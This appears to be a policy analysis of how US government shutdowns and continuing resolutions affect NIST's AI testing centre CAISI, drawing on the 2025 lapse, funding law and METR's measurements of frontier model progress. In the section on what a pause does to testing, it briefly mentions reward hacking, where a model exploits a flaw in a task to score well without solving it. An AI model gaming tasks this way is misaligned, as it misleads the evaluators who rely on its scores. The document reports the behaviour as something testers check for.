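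Exempt work can be routine. A laboratory that still has money Congress provided for its research can continue that research until the money runs out, and its staff receive their normal pay. Excepted work has no current funding, so staff usually wait for their pay. They may do only the part of their job that meets the exception.

Express permission is rare. The standard example is the Defense Department's power to buy food, fuel and other necessities before Congress has provided enough money. Social Security is an example of permission by necessary implication. Its benefits have permanent funding, but the staff who administer them are paid from annual appropriations. Civiletti concluded that these staff could keep working because the payments could not go out without them.

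A legal duty to do something is not enough to let an agency keep doing it during a funding lapse. The House Science Committee's bill to establish CAISI in law would therefore not let the center's staff work through a lapse just by giving the center testing duties.

Agency heads decide which work is excepted, consulting their lawyers and following Justice Department opinions and budget office guidance, according to OMB (2025). GAO can object afterwards, but agencies do not always change course. In 2021, GAO concluded that the Internal Revenue Service had broken the Act by processing tax payments during an earlier shutdown. The IRS did the same in 2025, arguing that it had to process the payments to protect them. To treat AI testing as an emergency, NIST would first have to persuade the Commerce Department's leaders and lawyers.

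### Applying the rules to NIST

Under the 2023 plan, Commerce would continue to run NIST's national time service and the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software security flaws. The plan's summary does not assign either service to one of the five grounds, but the emergency exception fits both, because communications networks rely on accurate time and attackers can exploit a newly published flaw before users fix it. In its website notice during the 2025 lapse, NIST described the database as excepted.

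Both services operate all year, so regular work can count as an emergency function if stopping it would create an immediate danger. The routine nature of CAISI's testing would therefore not automatically disqualify it.

Most ordinary research stops during a lapse. *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown* (Zhang, 2025) reports that science agencies planned to pause most of their own basic research while keeping some staff at work, without pay, to look after equipment. A NIST technician might be allowed to run the cooling system that protects an instrument, but not to use the instrument for a new experiment. For the 2025 lapse, NIST planned to keep 1,183 of its 3,426 employees (Friedman, 2025, *Shutdown plans*).

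**Calibrations**, in which NIST checks a customer's measuring instrument against a national standard, may or may not continue during a lapse. The work is exempt if customers' fees cover it and NIST may legally spend those fees during the lapse. If the staff depend on the annual appropriation, a routine calibration has to wait. An urgent one might be excepted, for example if a hospital could not safely deliver radiation treatment without it. The status of NIST's programme for accrediting outside laboratories is clearer, because it continued in 2025 on money from outside appropriations.

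**Semiconductor programmes** can continue on money from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funds domestic chip production and research. That makes them exempt, although NIST's notice loosely called them "excepted". In practice, this meant nobody had to show that stopping the programmes would endanger anyone. Bloomberg Tax's *Chips, Export Control Programs Continue as Government Shutters* (2025) reported that chip grants would continue while about 81% of Commerce employees went home.

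### Contractors without federal supervisors

A contractor can often keep working during a lapse if the agency committed the money beforehand. Under Commerce's 2023 plan, officials review each contract to see whether the work needs daily federal oversight or government buildings, equipment or computer systems. If it does, the work normally stops unless it supports an excepted function.

The Department of Commerce (2025) gave more detail in a notice to companies with contracts through its shared procurement office. The notice covered eight offices and bureaus but not NIST, so it is only a guide to how NIST might act. Contractors who had not received a stop-work order could continue until they needed new technical direction from the government. For services, the department expected existing direction to last up to two weeks. Companies could keep supplying products, software licences and subscriptions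 unless the department told them otherwise.

Suppose CAISI had hired an outside laboratory to run 500 fixed test questions on a model and score the answers. The laboratory could probably finish during a lapse if it had its own access to the model and the contract already covered the cost. It would have to stop if the model behaved unexpectedly and only a furloughed CAISI scientist could decide what to test next. CAISI's subscription to rented computing power might also continue, but its furloughed staff could not use it.

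Contractors are therefore most useful in a short lapse and for work that CAISI has planned in detail. They are less able to replace staff in exploratory testing, where each result affects the next step. Zhang also notes that contractors become more likely to run out of money as a shutdown goes on.

### Is testing a frontier model emergency work?

No special rule covers AI testing, so NIST would have to apply the general test for emergencies. The argument for treating a test of dangerous capabilities as excepted has three premises:

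1. The test helps protect human life.
2. It is reasonably likely that the model could contribute to serious harm.
3. Delaying the test would compromise safety in some significant degree, and the danger is close.

The legal test combines the second and third premises, but separating them makes the disagreements clearer.

NIST could explain how testing protects life. A test could reveal that a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, and the developer could then add safeguards before anyone misused it. The objection is that CAISI's testing is voluntary, so a company could refuse to take part or release its model despite a bad result. When the center became CAISI in 2025, CIO Dive reported that it would develop voluntary standards and seek agreements with developers.

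This objection weakens the first premise but does not defeat it. The National Weather Service keeps issuing storm warnings during a lapse, even though people can ignore them. The vulnerability database also protects people only if someone acts on its information. NIST would need evidence that someone would act on a test result, such as a developer's promise to fix serious problems before release.

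A model that performs well on a dangerous task in a test may never help anyone commit an attack, because the user might lack materials or practical skill, or the model's safeguards might work. Aviation and food safety officials have long experience of what happens when their safety systems fail. There is much less experience with harm from frontier models, so it is harder to say whether that harm is reasonably likely.

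The law does not require certainty, though. Meat inspectors may work in a short lapse without knowing that a particular shipment is contaminated. For an AI model, evidence about that model would count for more than general concern about advanced AI. Results from the developer's own tests showing that the model helped beginners complete several steps in making a pathogen, or that an earlier version came close to doing so, would be much stronger evidence than a high score on a general knowledge test.

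For routine testing, the hardest premise to defend is that delay matters enough to justify continuing the work during a lapse. If CAISI is comparing models that have been public for months, a pause of a few weeks probably adds little risk. A project to improve test methods might save lives eventually, but so might most safety research, and the 1990 amendment keeps agencies from treating all of it as an emergency.

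The case is stronger for a test before release, because developers may not wait for the government to reopen. Agencies normally assume that private business will continue during a short lapse, so they could assume the same of a planned release. Meat inspection is an imperfect comparison, though, because companies cannot sell meat without federal inspection, while a developer can release a model without CAISI's approval. The developer could also make CAISI's work less urgent by running its own tests or postponing the release.

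On these facts, CAISI's ordinary testing programme probably does not qualify as excepted. But the exceptions apply to each activity separately, so one test could qualify even if the rest of the programme had to stop.

### An imminent release or an active attack

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 20 December, eight days into a lapse. The developer's own tests suggest the model could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. The developer has given CAISI access and agreed to add safeguards if CAISI confirms the result. All three premises are much stronger in this case, because there is specific evidence of danger, a deadline within the lapse and a clear way for the test to prevent harm.

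The developer's plans could change the answer. If the developer agreed to wait until the government reopened, the test would no longer be urgent. If it intended to release the model regardless of what CAISI found, the test could still help other agencies prepare, but NIST would have to explain how that preparation would protect people.

Even in the strongest version of this case, NIST could recall only the people needed for the urgent test. Commerce's 2023 plan allows the department to recall furloughed employees when new circumstances require excepted work, and to furlough them again afterwards. NIST could also commit money for essential supplies. Civiletti reasoned that if Congress let the government employ firefighters in an emergency, it must have meant them to have water and fire engines. By the same reasoning, CAISI could rent the computing power needed for the test.

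The case would be even stronger during an active attack. If criminals were using a model to break into hospital systems, and CAISI could help find a way to block them, delay could put patients at immediate risk. CAISI would still have to provide something that other available experts could not.

CAISI might also support another agency, such as the FBI. The executive branch has sometimes treated one agency's work as excepted because another agency needed it for its own excepted work. GAO rejected that reasoning in a case about emergency fishing rules that the National Archives published during a shutdown. CAISI would have a stronger legal case for continuing if its own work met the emergency test.

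The administration could instead argue from national security and the President's constitutional powers. The Justice Department has never fully listed what those powers cover, and Dellinger advised using them cautiously because courts had been sceptical. Commerce did rely more on national security to justify continuing work in 2025. *Trump to Keep Tariff Probes Running Through Government Shutdown* (Korte, 2025) reports that the department had previously planned to continue certain tariff investigations with unexpired funds, but now described them as necessary for national security.

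If Commerce can treat tariff investigations this way, it could plausibly do the same for tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The comparison shows how much discretion officials have, but it doesn't establish that either activity meets the Act's requirements.

### What the 2025 plan allowed CAISI to do

The Commerce Department's 2025 plan treated CAISI's continuing work as exempt. Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* quotes the plan's provision that "certain activities" of the center "funded through means other than annual appropriations may continue". An important test that relied on annual appropriations would therefore have to stop unless it met one of the exceptions, even though a test of a harmless model could continue with other funding.

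NIST's AI safety project under the Technology Modernization Fund would be an example if CAISI took part in it. Money from another agency could also qualify if that agency's funding had not lapsed and the law allowed the arrangement.

NIST also had a larger source of money, $75.8 million in STRS funds left over from earlier years. On a budget of $10 million a year, CAISI would need about $1.2 million to operate for 43 days, less than 2% of that balance.

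Before using leftover money, an agency has to check three things:

- The expense has a reasonable connection to the purpose for which Congress provided the money.
- No other appropriation covers the expense more specifically.
- No law forbids the payment.

AI testing should pass the first check easily, because the STRS account normally pays for CAISI. Leftover money with a narrower purpose, such as disaster relief, would not be suitable.

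Other agencies do rely on leftover money. The Department of Energy's (2025) standing policy is to operate on money from earlier years until it runs out, and only then limit itself to excepted work. Within Commerce, the Census Bureau planned to use its leftover money for the minimum work needed to protect data, computer systems and property, according to The Census Project's *Commerce Department Shares Government Shutdown Plans for Census Bureau* (2025).

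But NIST could not simply plan to do the same for CAISI. In a September 2025 email, OMB (2025) told agencies that their shutdown plans should not "repurpose" balances or assume that they could transfer money between accounts. An agency that wanted to do either had to request an exception, which OMB would consider case by case.

The email did not define "repurpose". The most natural reading is that NIST could continue an AI project that already had its own money, but needed OMB's approval to pay CAISI's testers with leftover money meant for another laboratory. The law might allow that use, since both activities belong to STRS, but the instruction would still keep it out of NIST's plan. A project with no money of its own would therefore have to stop, even if the account as a whole had plenty.

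The administration took a much broader view of leftover money when it wanted to pay the armed forces. In October 2025, President Trump ordered the Defense Department to find money for military pay, and the department reportedly used balances from its research accounts. The White House argued in talking points that those balances became available because the usual pay appropriation had lapsed. The Congressional Research Service said this reasoning appeared to be new. Using leftover STRS money for CAISI would have required a less ambitious legal argument, but NIST would still have needed OMB to agree.

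## What the 43-day shutdown of 2025 stopped at NIST

For the 2025 shutdown, NIST planned to halt most of its research and send home 2,243 of its 3,426 employees. The best-documented stoppage was in its tests of face and iris recognition software, which it suspended for the whole shutdown. Whether CAISI kept testing AI models is unknown.

Most early reports on the shutdown drew on plans that agencies had written in September, and events did not always follow them. On 1 October, Nuclear News' *DOE, NRC prepare for government shutdown* (2025) reported that the Department of Energy would furlough about 8,100 people and keep around 5,700. But the department's nuclear weapons agency had enough money left to keep its staff at work for almost three weeks. NIST's planned figures likewise show what it expected to do, and are only indirect evidence of what it did.

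### The employees NIST planned to keep

NIST planned to keep 1,183 employees, or 34.5% of its workforce, working during the shutdown. Some were exempt, such as those working on semiconductor research and laboratory accreditation, and others were excepted, such as the staff of the National Vulnerability Database. It is unclear how many were in each group.

The Commerce Department as a whole planned to keep a much smaller share of its staff than NIST did. It expected to furlough about 81%, or some 34,700 people, according to Bloomberg Tax. NIST's funding from the CHIPS and Science Act may explain part of the difference.

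Keeping a third of the staff keeps less than a third of the work going. Suppose a laboratory group has 30 people and ten stay. Six work on a semiconductor project with its own funding, and four look after cooling systems and instruments. The semiconductor project continues almost as normal, but the group's other research stops. Even the six may lose time if they need a furloughed colleague to approve a purchase or repair a computer.

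The furlough covered 29 working days, excluding weekends and two public holidays. If NIST followed its plan throughout, it lost about 65,000 days of staff time, equal to a full year's work by 260 people, or 7.6% of its total staff time for a year. The actual loss could be higher if some exempt projects ran out of money, or lower if NIST recalled people for urgent work.

### Face and iris tests

NIST continuously tests face and iris recognition algorithms submitted by companies and publishes the results. During the shutdown, it posted a notice that it had suspended the tests and would not process submissions or answer questions until funding returned, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*.

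Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reports that NIST paused the tests from early August to 8 September 2025 for a system upgrade. The tests then ran for 23 days before the shutdown stopped them again. Anyone who looked only at that autumn's results could therefore blame the shutdown for a delay that began in August.

How much the suspension affected a company depended on when it was next due to submit. Under the rules in NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a company can enter a new algorithm in the main tests once every four months. A company that submitted in early September could not have entered again until January, so the suspension would not have delayed its next entry, though it could have delayed the results of its September entry. A company due to submit on 2 October had to wait at least six weeks. Biometric Update predicted a crowded testing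 calendar later in the year.

These tests are the closest documented parallel to CAISI's work, because in both cases NIST staff run outside developers' software and measure how it performs. Their suspension shows that a shutdown can completely stop a testing programme even when it does not depend on a delicate physical laboratory. CAISI's testing may still have continued, because CAISI may have had other funding.

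### Other technical work

For most of NIST's other work, there is evidence of plans or warnings but little of what happened. On 30 September, Crouzier (2025), in *NOTICE*, told users of a NIST data-validation tool that it might go offline and that staff would not answer questions. Users could install a copy on their own computers. McCaffrey (2025), in *NOTICE*, gave a similar warning about tools for checking health survey and cancer registry data. Neither NIST employee had been told whether the servers would stay on, and it is unclear whether the servers did.

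NIST stopped updating most of its website during the lapse, and it accepted forms but did not reply to them. It continued to update the pages for laboratory accreditation, the semiconductor programmes and the vulnerability database, which is good evidence that those programmes had staff at work, though it doesn't show how much they got done.

| Work | Plan or warning | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
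| Most laboratory research | Would stop | No project-by-project account |
| Face and iris software tests | None known | NIST suspended them |
| Health-data checking tools | Might go offline | Unclear |
| Laboratory accreditation | Could continue on outside money | Web pages still updated |
| Semiconductor programmes | Would continue on CHIPS Act money | Web pages still updated |
| Vulnerability database | Would continue as excepted work | Web pages still updated |
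| Calibrations | Depended on funding and urgency | Unclear |
| CAISI | "Certain activities" could continue | Unclear |

NIST's website notice did not mention calibrations, but it gave only examples of continuing programmes, so the omission is not evidence that calibrations stopped.

Publications are also a poor measure of the shutdown's effect. An article that NIST scientists had finished in the summer could still appear in an outside journal in October. A technical guide meant for NIST's own website would probably have had to wait, even if it was finished before the lapse.

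### CAISI between 1 October and 12 November

CAISI was active until the day before the lapse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on 12 September, describes how the company gave the center access to its systems at various stages of development for ongoing testing. On 30 September, NIST released CAISI's evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

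There is no known CAISI publication, public meeting or staff statement from the 43-day shutdown. The Commerce Department's plan allowed the center to continue work with funding from outside annual appropriations, but the plan doesn't show whether it did. The lack of public output is little evidence either way, since NIST had frozen most of its website and could not easily have published a finished report.

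The first dated evaluation after the shutdown was of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 6 November, six days before the shutdown ended. CAISI says it evaluated the model "in November 2025" and published the results on 12 December. Testing could have begun during the last week of the shutdown or after NIST reopened.

CAISI had enough time to do all the testing after reopening. Moonshot had released the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it works, so CAISI could download and run the model without negotiating access. It used eight benchmarks, covering hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and measured censorship in four languages. Most of the methods came from the DeepSeek evaluation, so staff did not have to design new tests. If work began on 13 November, they had 18 days left in the month. The report compares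 how often people had downloaded various models a month after release, which shows that staff were still working on it in December.

The two evaluations appeared 73 days apart. CAISI published so few evaluations that a gap of this length was not unusual, so the shutdown may not have caused it. The next model evaluation on NIST's list of the center's work is of DeepSeek V4, which CAISI carried out in April 2026, at least 110 days after the Kimi report. NIST was open throughout that period. However, the list omits the Kimi evaluation, so it may omit others.

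Other work reappeared more slowly. On 8 January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. The docket number in the Federal Register (2026) begins with 2025, which suggests that NIST opened the docket in 2025. The number does not show whether staff had planned to publish the request earlier.

CAISI's output is consistent with a complete stop in testing, a few continuing projects or nearly normal work on outside money. Staff timesheets and computing records from October and early November would show which happened.

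### The attempted layoffs

A furlough is temporary, but the administration also tried to use the shutdown to end some jobs permanently. In late September, OMB (2025) told agencies to consider layoffs in programmes that had lost their funding. According to Zhang, these programmes had no other source of money and did not match the President's priorities. None of the science agencies' updated shutdown plans mentioned layoffs, although the agencies posted most of these plans after OMB's instruction.

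Two public-sector unions sued on 30 September, before the lapse began. They challenged OMB's threat of layoffs and a separate instruction from the Office of Personnel Management, which allowed staff to work during the shutdown if an agency needed them to carry out layoffs. Most NIST scientists, by contrast, had to stay at home.

By mid-October, NIST had laid off fewer than 40 people, or about 1% of its staff, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop*. The layoffs affected the Manufacturing Extension Partnership and the Baldrige programme, which helps organizations improve their performance. The administration had already proposed eliminating both in its budget request.

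An OMB court filing put layoffs across the Commerce Department at about 600, but a department official told Axios that the number was closer to 440 and could not explain the difference. NIST accounted for less than a tenth of either total.

A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs the same week. The Department of Commerce (2025) later posted a notice about a court order delaying layoffs at the Census Bureau, the Minority Business Development Agency and the Patent and Trademark Office. The notice did not name NIST, so it does not show how the litigation affected NIST's employees.

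The law that ended the shutdown reversed the recent layoffs and banned new ones until 30 January 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill*. This should have restored the jobs at NIST, though it is unclear how many of the people returned. An industry source had told Axios in October that the cuts would be permanent and that contractors would take over technical roles. That prediction was wrong for the layoffs made during the shutdown, at least until the ban expired.

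These layoffs are weak evidence of damage to AI testing, because the reported losses at NIST were in manufacturing support and business improvement. Earlier cuts affected CAISI more directly. Just before the shutdown's effects began, Axios reported that many employees of the AI center and the semiconductor office had lost their jobs earlier in 2025, when NIST still had funding.

### Reopening in November

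The Senate approved the funding deal on 10 November and the House passed it 222 to 209 on 12 November, according to AERA's *Federal Government Shutdown Ends, Funding and Data Activities Resume*. The Department of Commerce (2025) had told employees in its second furlough letter, from the end of October, to return on the next workday after funding resumed, which for most of them was Thursday 13 November.

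The deal that ended the shutdown guaranteed back pay to furloughed staff, so the government paid them for time they did not work. If CAISI had a yearly payroll of $7 million and sent everyone home, about $800,000 of that payroll would have covered time not worked. The center would also have had six fewer weeks to complete the year's projects.

After the shutdown, the National Science Foundation had to reschedule more than 300 meetings to review grant applications, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and put restoring its ability to make awards among its first priorities. This is only a limited guide to the backlog at NIST, because the foundation mainly funds outside research, while NIST carries out much of its own.

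NIST has not published a comparable account of its restart. The time needed would vary widely between experiments. Scientists might only need to check an instrument that had stayed cold and powered before taking new measurements, but they might have to restart one that had been shut down, wait for stable conditions and recalibrate it. An interrupted series of measurements could be useless if the results from before and after the gap could not be compared.

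Computer systems can also be slow to recover. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Government Shutdown to Slash Federal Cybersecurity Staff*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that after a shutdown "IT doesn't simply switch back on", because work has piled up and projects have fallen behind schedule. He made this prediction at the start of October, so it doesn't describe how NIST actually recovered.

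NIST updated the DeepSeek announcement on 20 November, a week after reopening, and published the Kimi evaluation on 12 December. CAISI could therefore produce a full report within a month of reopening. It is unclear how much other work it postponed to do so.

### The 35-day lapse of 2018–19

NIST also lost its funding in the previous long shutdown, from 22 December 2018 to 25 January 2019. That lapse was eight days shorter and included the holidays, so NIST lost 22 working days, compared with 29 in 2025.

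There is less evidence about NIST from the earlier lapse, but it suggests a similar pattern. Work that needed NIST's staff was at risk of delay, while outside organizations could continue on their own. *How the U.S. government shutdown affects us*, by the security testing company atsec, appears to date from that lapse. It warned customers that NIST's validation of encryption products could delay their projects. atsec kept testing and could complete its reports, but only NIST could issue the validation.

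During an earlier shutdown, a different US security certification scheme seemed unaffected. The National Security Agency runs that scheme and is part of the Defense Department, which already had its full-year appropriation. In 2025 none of the 12 spending bills was law when the lapse began, so a company was less likely to find another federal programme still open.

Two notices that appear to date from January 2019 describe what happened to NIST's grant recipients and contractors. Researchers with NIST grants generally continued if they already had their money and did not need NIST's buildings, equipment or staff. NIST kept its grant payment system available throughout. Contractors continued under similar conditions. Those who could not deliver goods had to arrange a new date, and NIST told companies to contact its contracting officers if their contracts needed more money or a decision to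 extend them.

Finishing this paperwork takes time after staff return, and some losses are permanent. Zhang notes that only some federal contractors received back pay after the 2019 shutdown. A contractor that sends specialists home without pay may lose them to another employer, even if the government reopens with all its staff.

### How the nuclear weapons agency used its reserves

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons, entered the 2025 lapse under a different policy, which was to keep working normally until its available money ran out. In its contingency plan, the department predicted "no disruption" from a lapse of five days or less, according to Exchange Monitor's *Federal government shutting down, NNSA likely not affected*.

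Under the Department of Energy's plan, staff with another source of funding would keep working after the leftover money from annual appropriations ran out. Once that other funding ran out too, only excepted work would continue.

On 2 October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the NNSA had eight more days of funding. A spokesperson said in Nuclear News' *NNSA to use essential—but unpaid—workers to keep weapons stockpile safe* that the agency was using all its budget and contract powers to continue for as long as possible. It did not furlough staff until 20 October, ten days after Wright had expected the money to run out.

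The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) furloughed 1,400 employees and kept about 400 at work without pay (Nuclear News, *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month*, 2025). This was the first furlough in the agency's 25-year history. About 150 of the furloughed employees worked in its field offices (AIP's FYI, *The Week of Oct 27, 2025*, 2025).

The agency's reserves did not all run out at the same time. Its office for transporting nuclear weapons and materials had enough money to last until 27 October, and more than 3,000 contractors at the Nevada National Security Site had pay until at least the end of the month. An agency can therefore run out of money for the people who supervise one essential activity while it still has money for another.

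The reserves covered 12 of the 29 working days in the 43-day lapse. They postponed the furlough but did little to reduce its scale, since the NNSA then furloughed 78% of its federal staff, compared with the 65% that NIST had planned. Similar reserves would have kept an agency running through a two-week shutdown with almost no interruption.

NIST's STRS account had about $60 million left over from earlier years, excluding money for disaster relief and old earmarks. On paper, that was enough to fund the laboratories at their normal rate for 26 days, but NIST planned to send most of its staff home at the start of the lapse.

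The balance may overstate what NIST could have used. Managers may already have promised some of it to particular projects, and NIST may have used some to pay some of the 1,183 employees who stayed. NIST would also have needed OMB's approval to repurpose the rest. The Department of Energy's policy of spending leftover money first was already in place in December 2024, according to *Nuclear weapons complex plans for possible government shutdown* (Salem, 2025).

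CAISI needed only about $1.2 million for all 43 days, so permission to use a reserve would probably matter more than the reserve's size. NIST could reduce the risk by setting aside leftover money for specific CAISI tests and getting OMB's approval before another lapse.

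## Do budget gaps interrupt the testing of frontier models?

A shutdown can stop CAISI from testing a model before its release. A continuing resolution is much less likely to do so because it lets existing testing continue. CAISI probably has bigger problems than budget gaps, since companies can release a model without its approval and its staff is too small to test everything.

The case for worrying about budget gaps rests on four premises:

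1. Frontier models improve so quickly that a few weeks matter.
2. Testing needs continuity, so a pause costs more than the days it lasts.
3. Funding gaps coincide with important releases.
4. Nobody else does the tests that CAISI misses.

A budget gap would do little harm if models changed slowly, if no important model came out during the gap, or if someone else did the tests. The need for continuity in testing increases whatever harm a gap does.

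### How much models change in 43 or 72 days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length means the time a skilled human needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to human working time, and the model usually finishes such a task much sooner.

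*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. On that trend, they would grow by 31% during a 43-day shutdown and by 57% during the 72 days of the current CR. The best public models in November 2026 could do tasks of up to 27 hours. After another 43 days on the same trend, that would rise to about 35 hours.

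These percentages depend on the doubling time rather than the horizons themselves, and the doubling time is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If a 10% margin also applies to the 3.6-month estimate, growth over 43 days is between 28% and 35%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might bias the trend.

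A more serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. If dangerous abilities follow the slower trend, they would change by less than 31% in 43 days. Neither set of figures directly measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, which is one of the things a government tester would most want to know.

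Developers and some of their critics disagree about how much a six-week delay matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay to the company's next model "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. But Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland describes the delay as affecting one large training run while the company's other research continues.

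A 43-day shutdown stops CAISI's testers but not the developers, so the government's knowledge of the developers' research falls 43 days further behind. A CR does not interrupt tests that CAISI already runs. The 57% growth over 72 days matters mainly for new work that has to wait, such as hiring a larger test team, which NIST will not do until it knows its budget.

Progress is also less smooth than the trend makes it look. Testers lose little during a funding gap unless a new model appears, but they can lose a great deal in one day if that model is much stronger than earlier ones. The premise that weeks can matter is therefore right, but the growth rate alone doesn't show which weeks do.

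### What a pause does to a testing programme

METR's account of its own work describes steps that a pause would disrupt. Staff first arrange access to the model. If the model is not public, they must set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behavior in the developer's software. For an openly available model, they need a computing supplier that runs it correctly and keeps none of METR's private test data.

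They then try the model on a small set of practice tasks to find the tools and settings that bring out its abilities. After that, they start the main test, with six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 in all. The attempts could finish in a day, but equipment often fails and tasks need repair. Reviewers also check for "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

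Most of that time is human work, so leaving the computers running during a furlough would not help much. A test in progress when funding lapsed would stay unfinished. CAISI's methods differ from METR's, and tests that need biologists or classified information could take longer.

| What testing needs | What a six-week pause does to it |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | Little for a public model; access to an unreleased one may expire |
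| Current tests | They lose part of their useful life |
| Computing power | Little, if the contract runs past the lapse |
| Staff with security clearances | Clearances normally survive, but people may leave |
| Contacts at companies | Most survive, but agreed testing dates pass |

Access to unreleased models is the part of testing that a shutdown disrupts most easily. A developer may give testers an early version for two weeks and replace it with a better one the following month. Testers who return after a 43-day shutdown then can't simply resume, because their earlier results apply to a version the developer no longer plans to release.

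Tests become outdated as models improve, even when staff are at work. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and by November it was using harder ones. Suppose CAISI builds a test set that stays useful until the best time horizon has doubled. On METR's trend, the set would last about 110 days. A 43-day shutdown would take up 39% of that time, leaving 67 days of work before CAISI had to replace the set.

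Losing experienced staff could affect testing even after a shutdown ends. During the 2025 shutdown, sources told Axios that the Commerce Department's AI goals would be hard to reach if it lost institutional knowledge, and that remaining staff would struggle to keep up with daily work. The sources were worried about layoffs rather than the pause itself. A specialist who returns from furlough still knows how the tests work and whom to call at a company.

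CAISI's quick evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking after the shutdown suggests that it still had the staff and methods it needed, but does not show how quickly it could regain access to an unreleased model. A pause probably delays work on public models by little more than its own length, but it could prevent a pre-release test from happening at all.

### Which releases fell in the gaps

The table lists major releases during and just after the 2025 shutdown, and the situation under the current CR. METR's dates are when it added each model to its public time horizon page.

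| Model | Release | NIST's position | CAISI report | Added by METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 15 October 2025 | Lapse | None known | Not listed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 6 November 2025 | Lapse | 12 December 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 12 November 2025 | Lapse, last day | None known | Not listed |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | Interim CR | None known | 3 February 2026 |
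| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | 19 November 2025 | Interim CR | None known | 19 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | Interim CR | None known | 19 December 2025 |
| All models | October–December 2026 | Interim CR | None known | – |

"None known" means that CAISI is not known to have published a report on the model. CAISI may still have tested some of these models privately, because companies can give it early access without either side announcing the results.

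The shutdown may have posed a greater risk to pre-release testing of the models released just after it ended. Google released Gemini 3 Pro three working days after NIST's staff returned. If CAISI had planned to test it during the two weeks before release, nine of those 14 days would have fallen in the shutdown. The overlap would have been eight days for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and three for Claude Opus 4.5. By contrast, CAISI could begin testing Kimi K2 Thinking after its release without losing access to the model.

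A long budget gap will nearly always coincide with some model release. METR added models to its page on 15 dates between 6 March 2025 and 8 May 2026, or about once a month. About 85% of the 43-day periods in that span include at least one of these dates, and every 72-day period does. The 43-day shutdown in 2025 included none, because it fell between the additions of 30 September and 19 November. These dates depend on METR's workload as well as on release dates, and METR skips some models, so the true share of 43-day periods with a notable release is probably higher.

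Few models are released during a funding lapse. NIST was closed on 43 of the 802 days from October 2024 to 11 December 2026. Including the two weeks after reopening brings the affected period to 57 days, so if developers released models evenly over time, a lapse would have affected about one pre-release test in 14. Almost any long shutdown does interrupt testing, but shutdowns cannot explain why most models have no public CAISI report.

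The 2026 releases do not help measure the effect of the CR. ABC News reported on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. NIST had its regular appropriation in August. A missing report on a model released in October or November could therefore result from a decision made before the CR.

A new lapse could come at a worse time. If one began on 12 December 2026 and also lasted 43 days, it would run until 23 January 2027. Anthropic has delayed its next model to January, but if Lifland is right that the delay is to the training run, the release could be much later.

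### Who else can test the models

Developers are better placed than anyone to test their own models, because they have full access, can test early versions during training, and their staff keep working during a US shutdown. But they also profit from releasing the models, which is why outside tests are valuable. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but ABC News found that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

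In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require both a company's own risk assessments and outside tests. Government agencies, private organizations licensed by them, or both would test frontier models. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees.

Independent evaluators can keep working through a shutdown, but they are also small. One of them, METR, says it may skip releases or measure them late because its capacity is limited. It added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its time horizon results on the day OpenAI released the model, and must have had access beforehand, since a test takes at least a week. It added Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after release. METR's time horizon tests also provide little information about biological weapons risks.

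Evaluators with deeper access face a different limit, on what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts.

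That is a substitute for some government testing, because evaluators saw the evidence even though the public could not. It is less useful to a federal official deciding whether to warn hospitals or water companies about a model, because the official would need METR's permission, and probably Anthropic's, to see the details.

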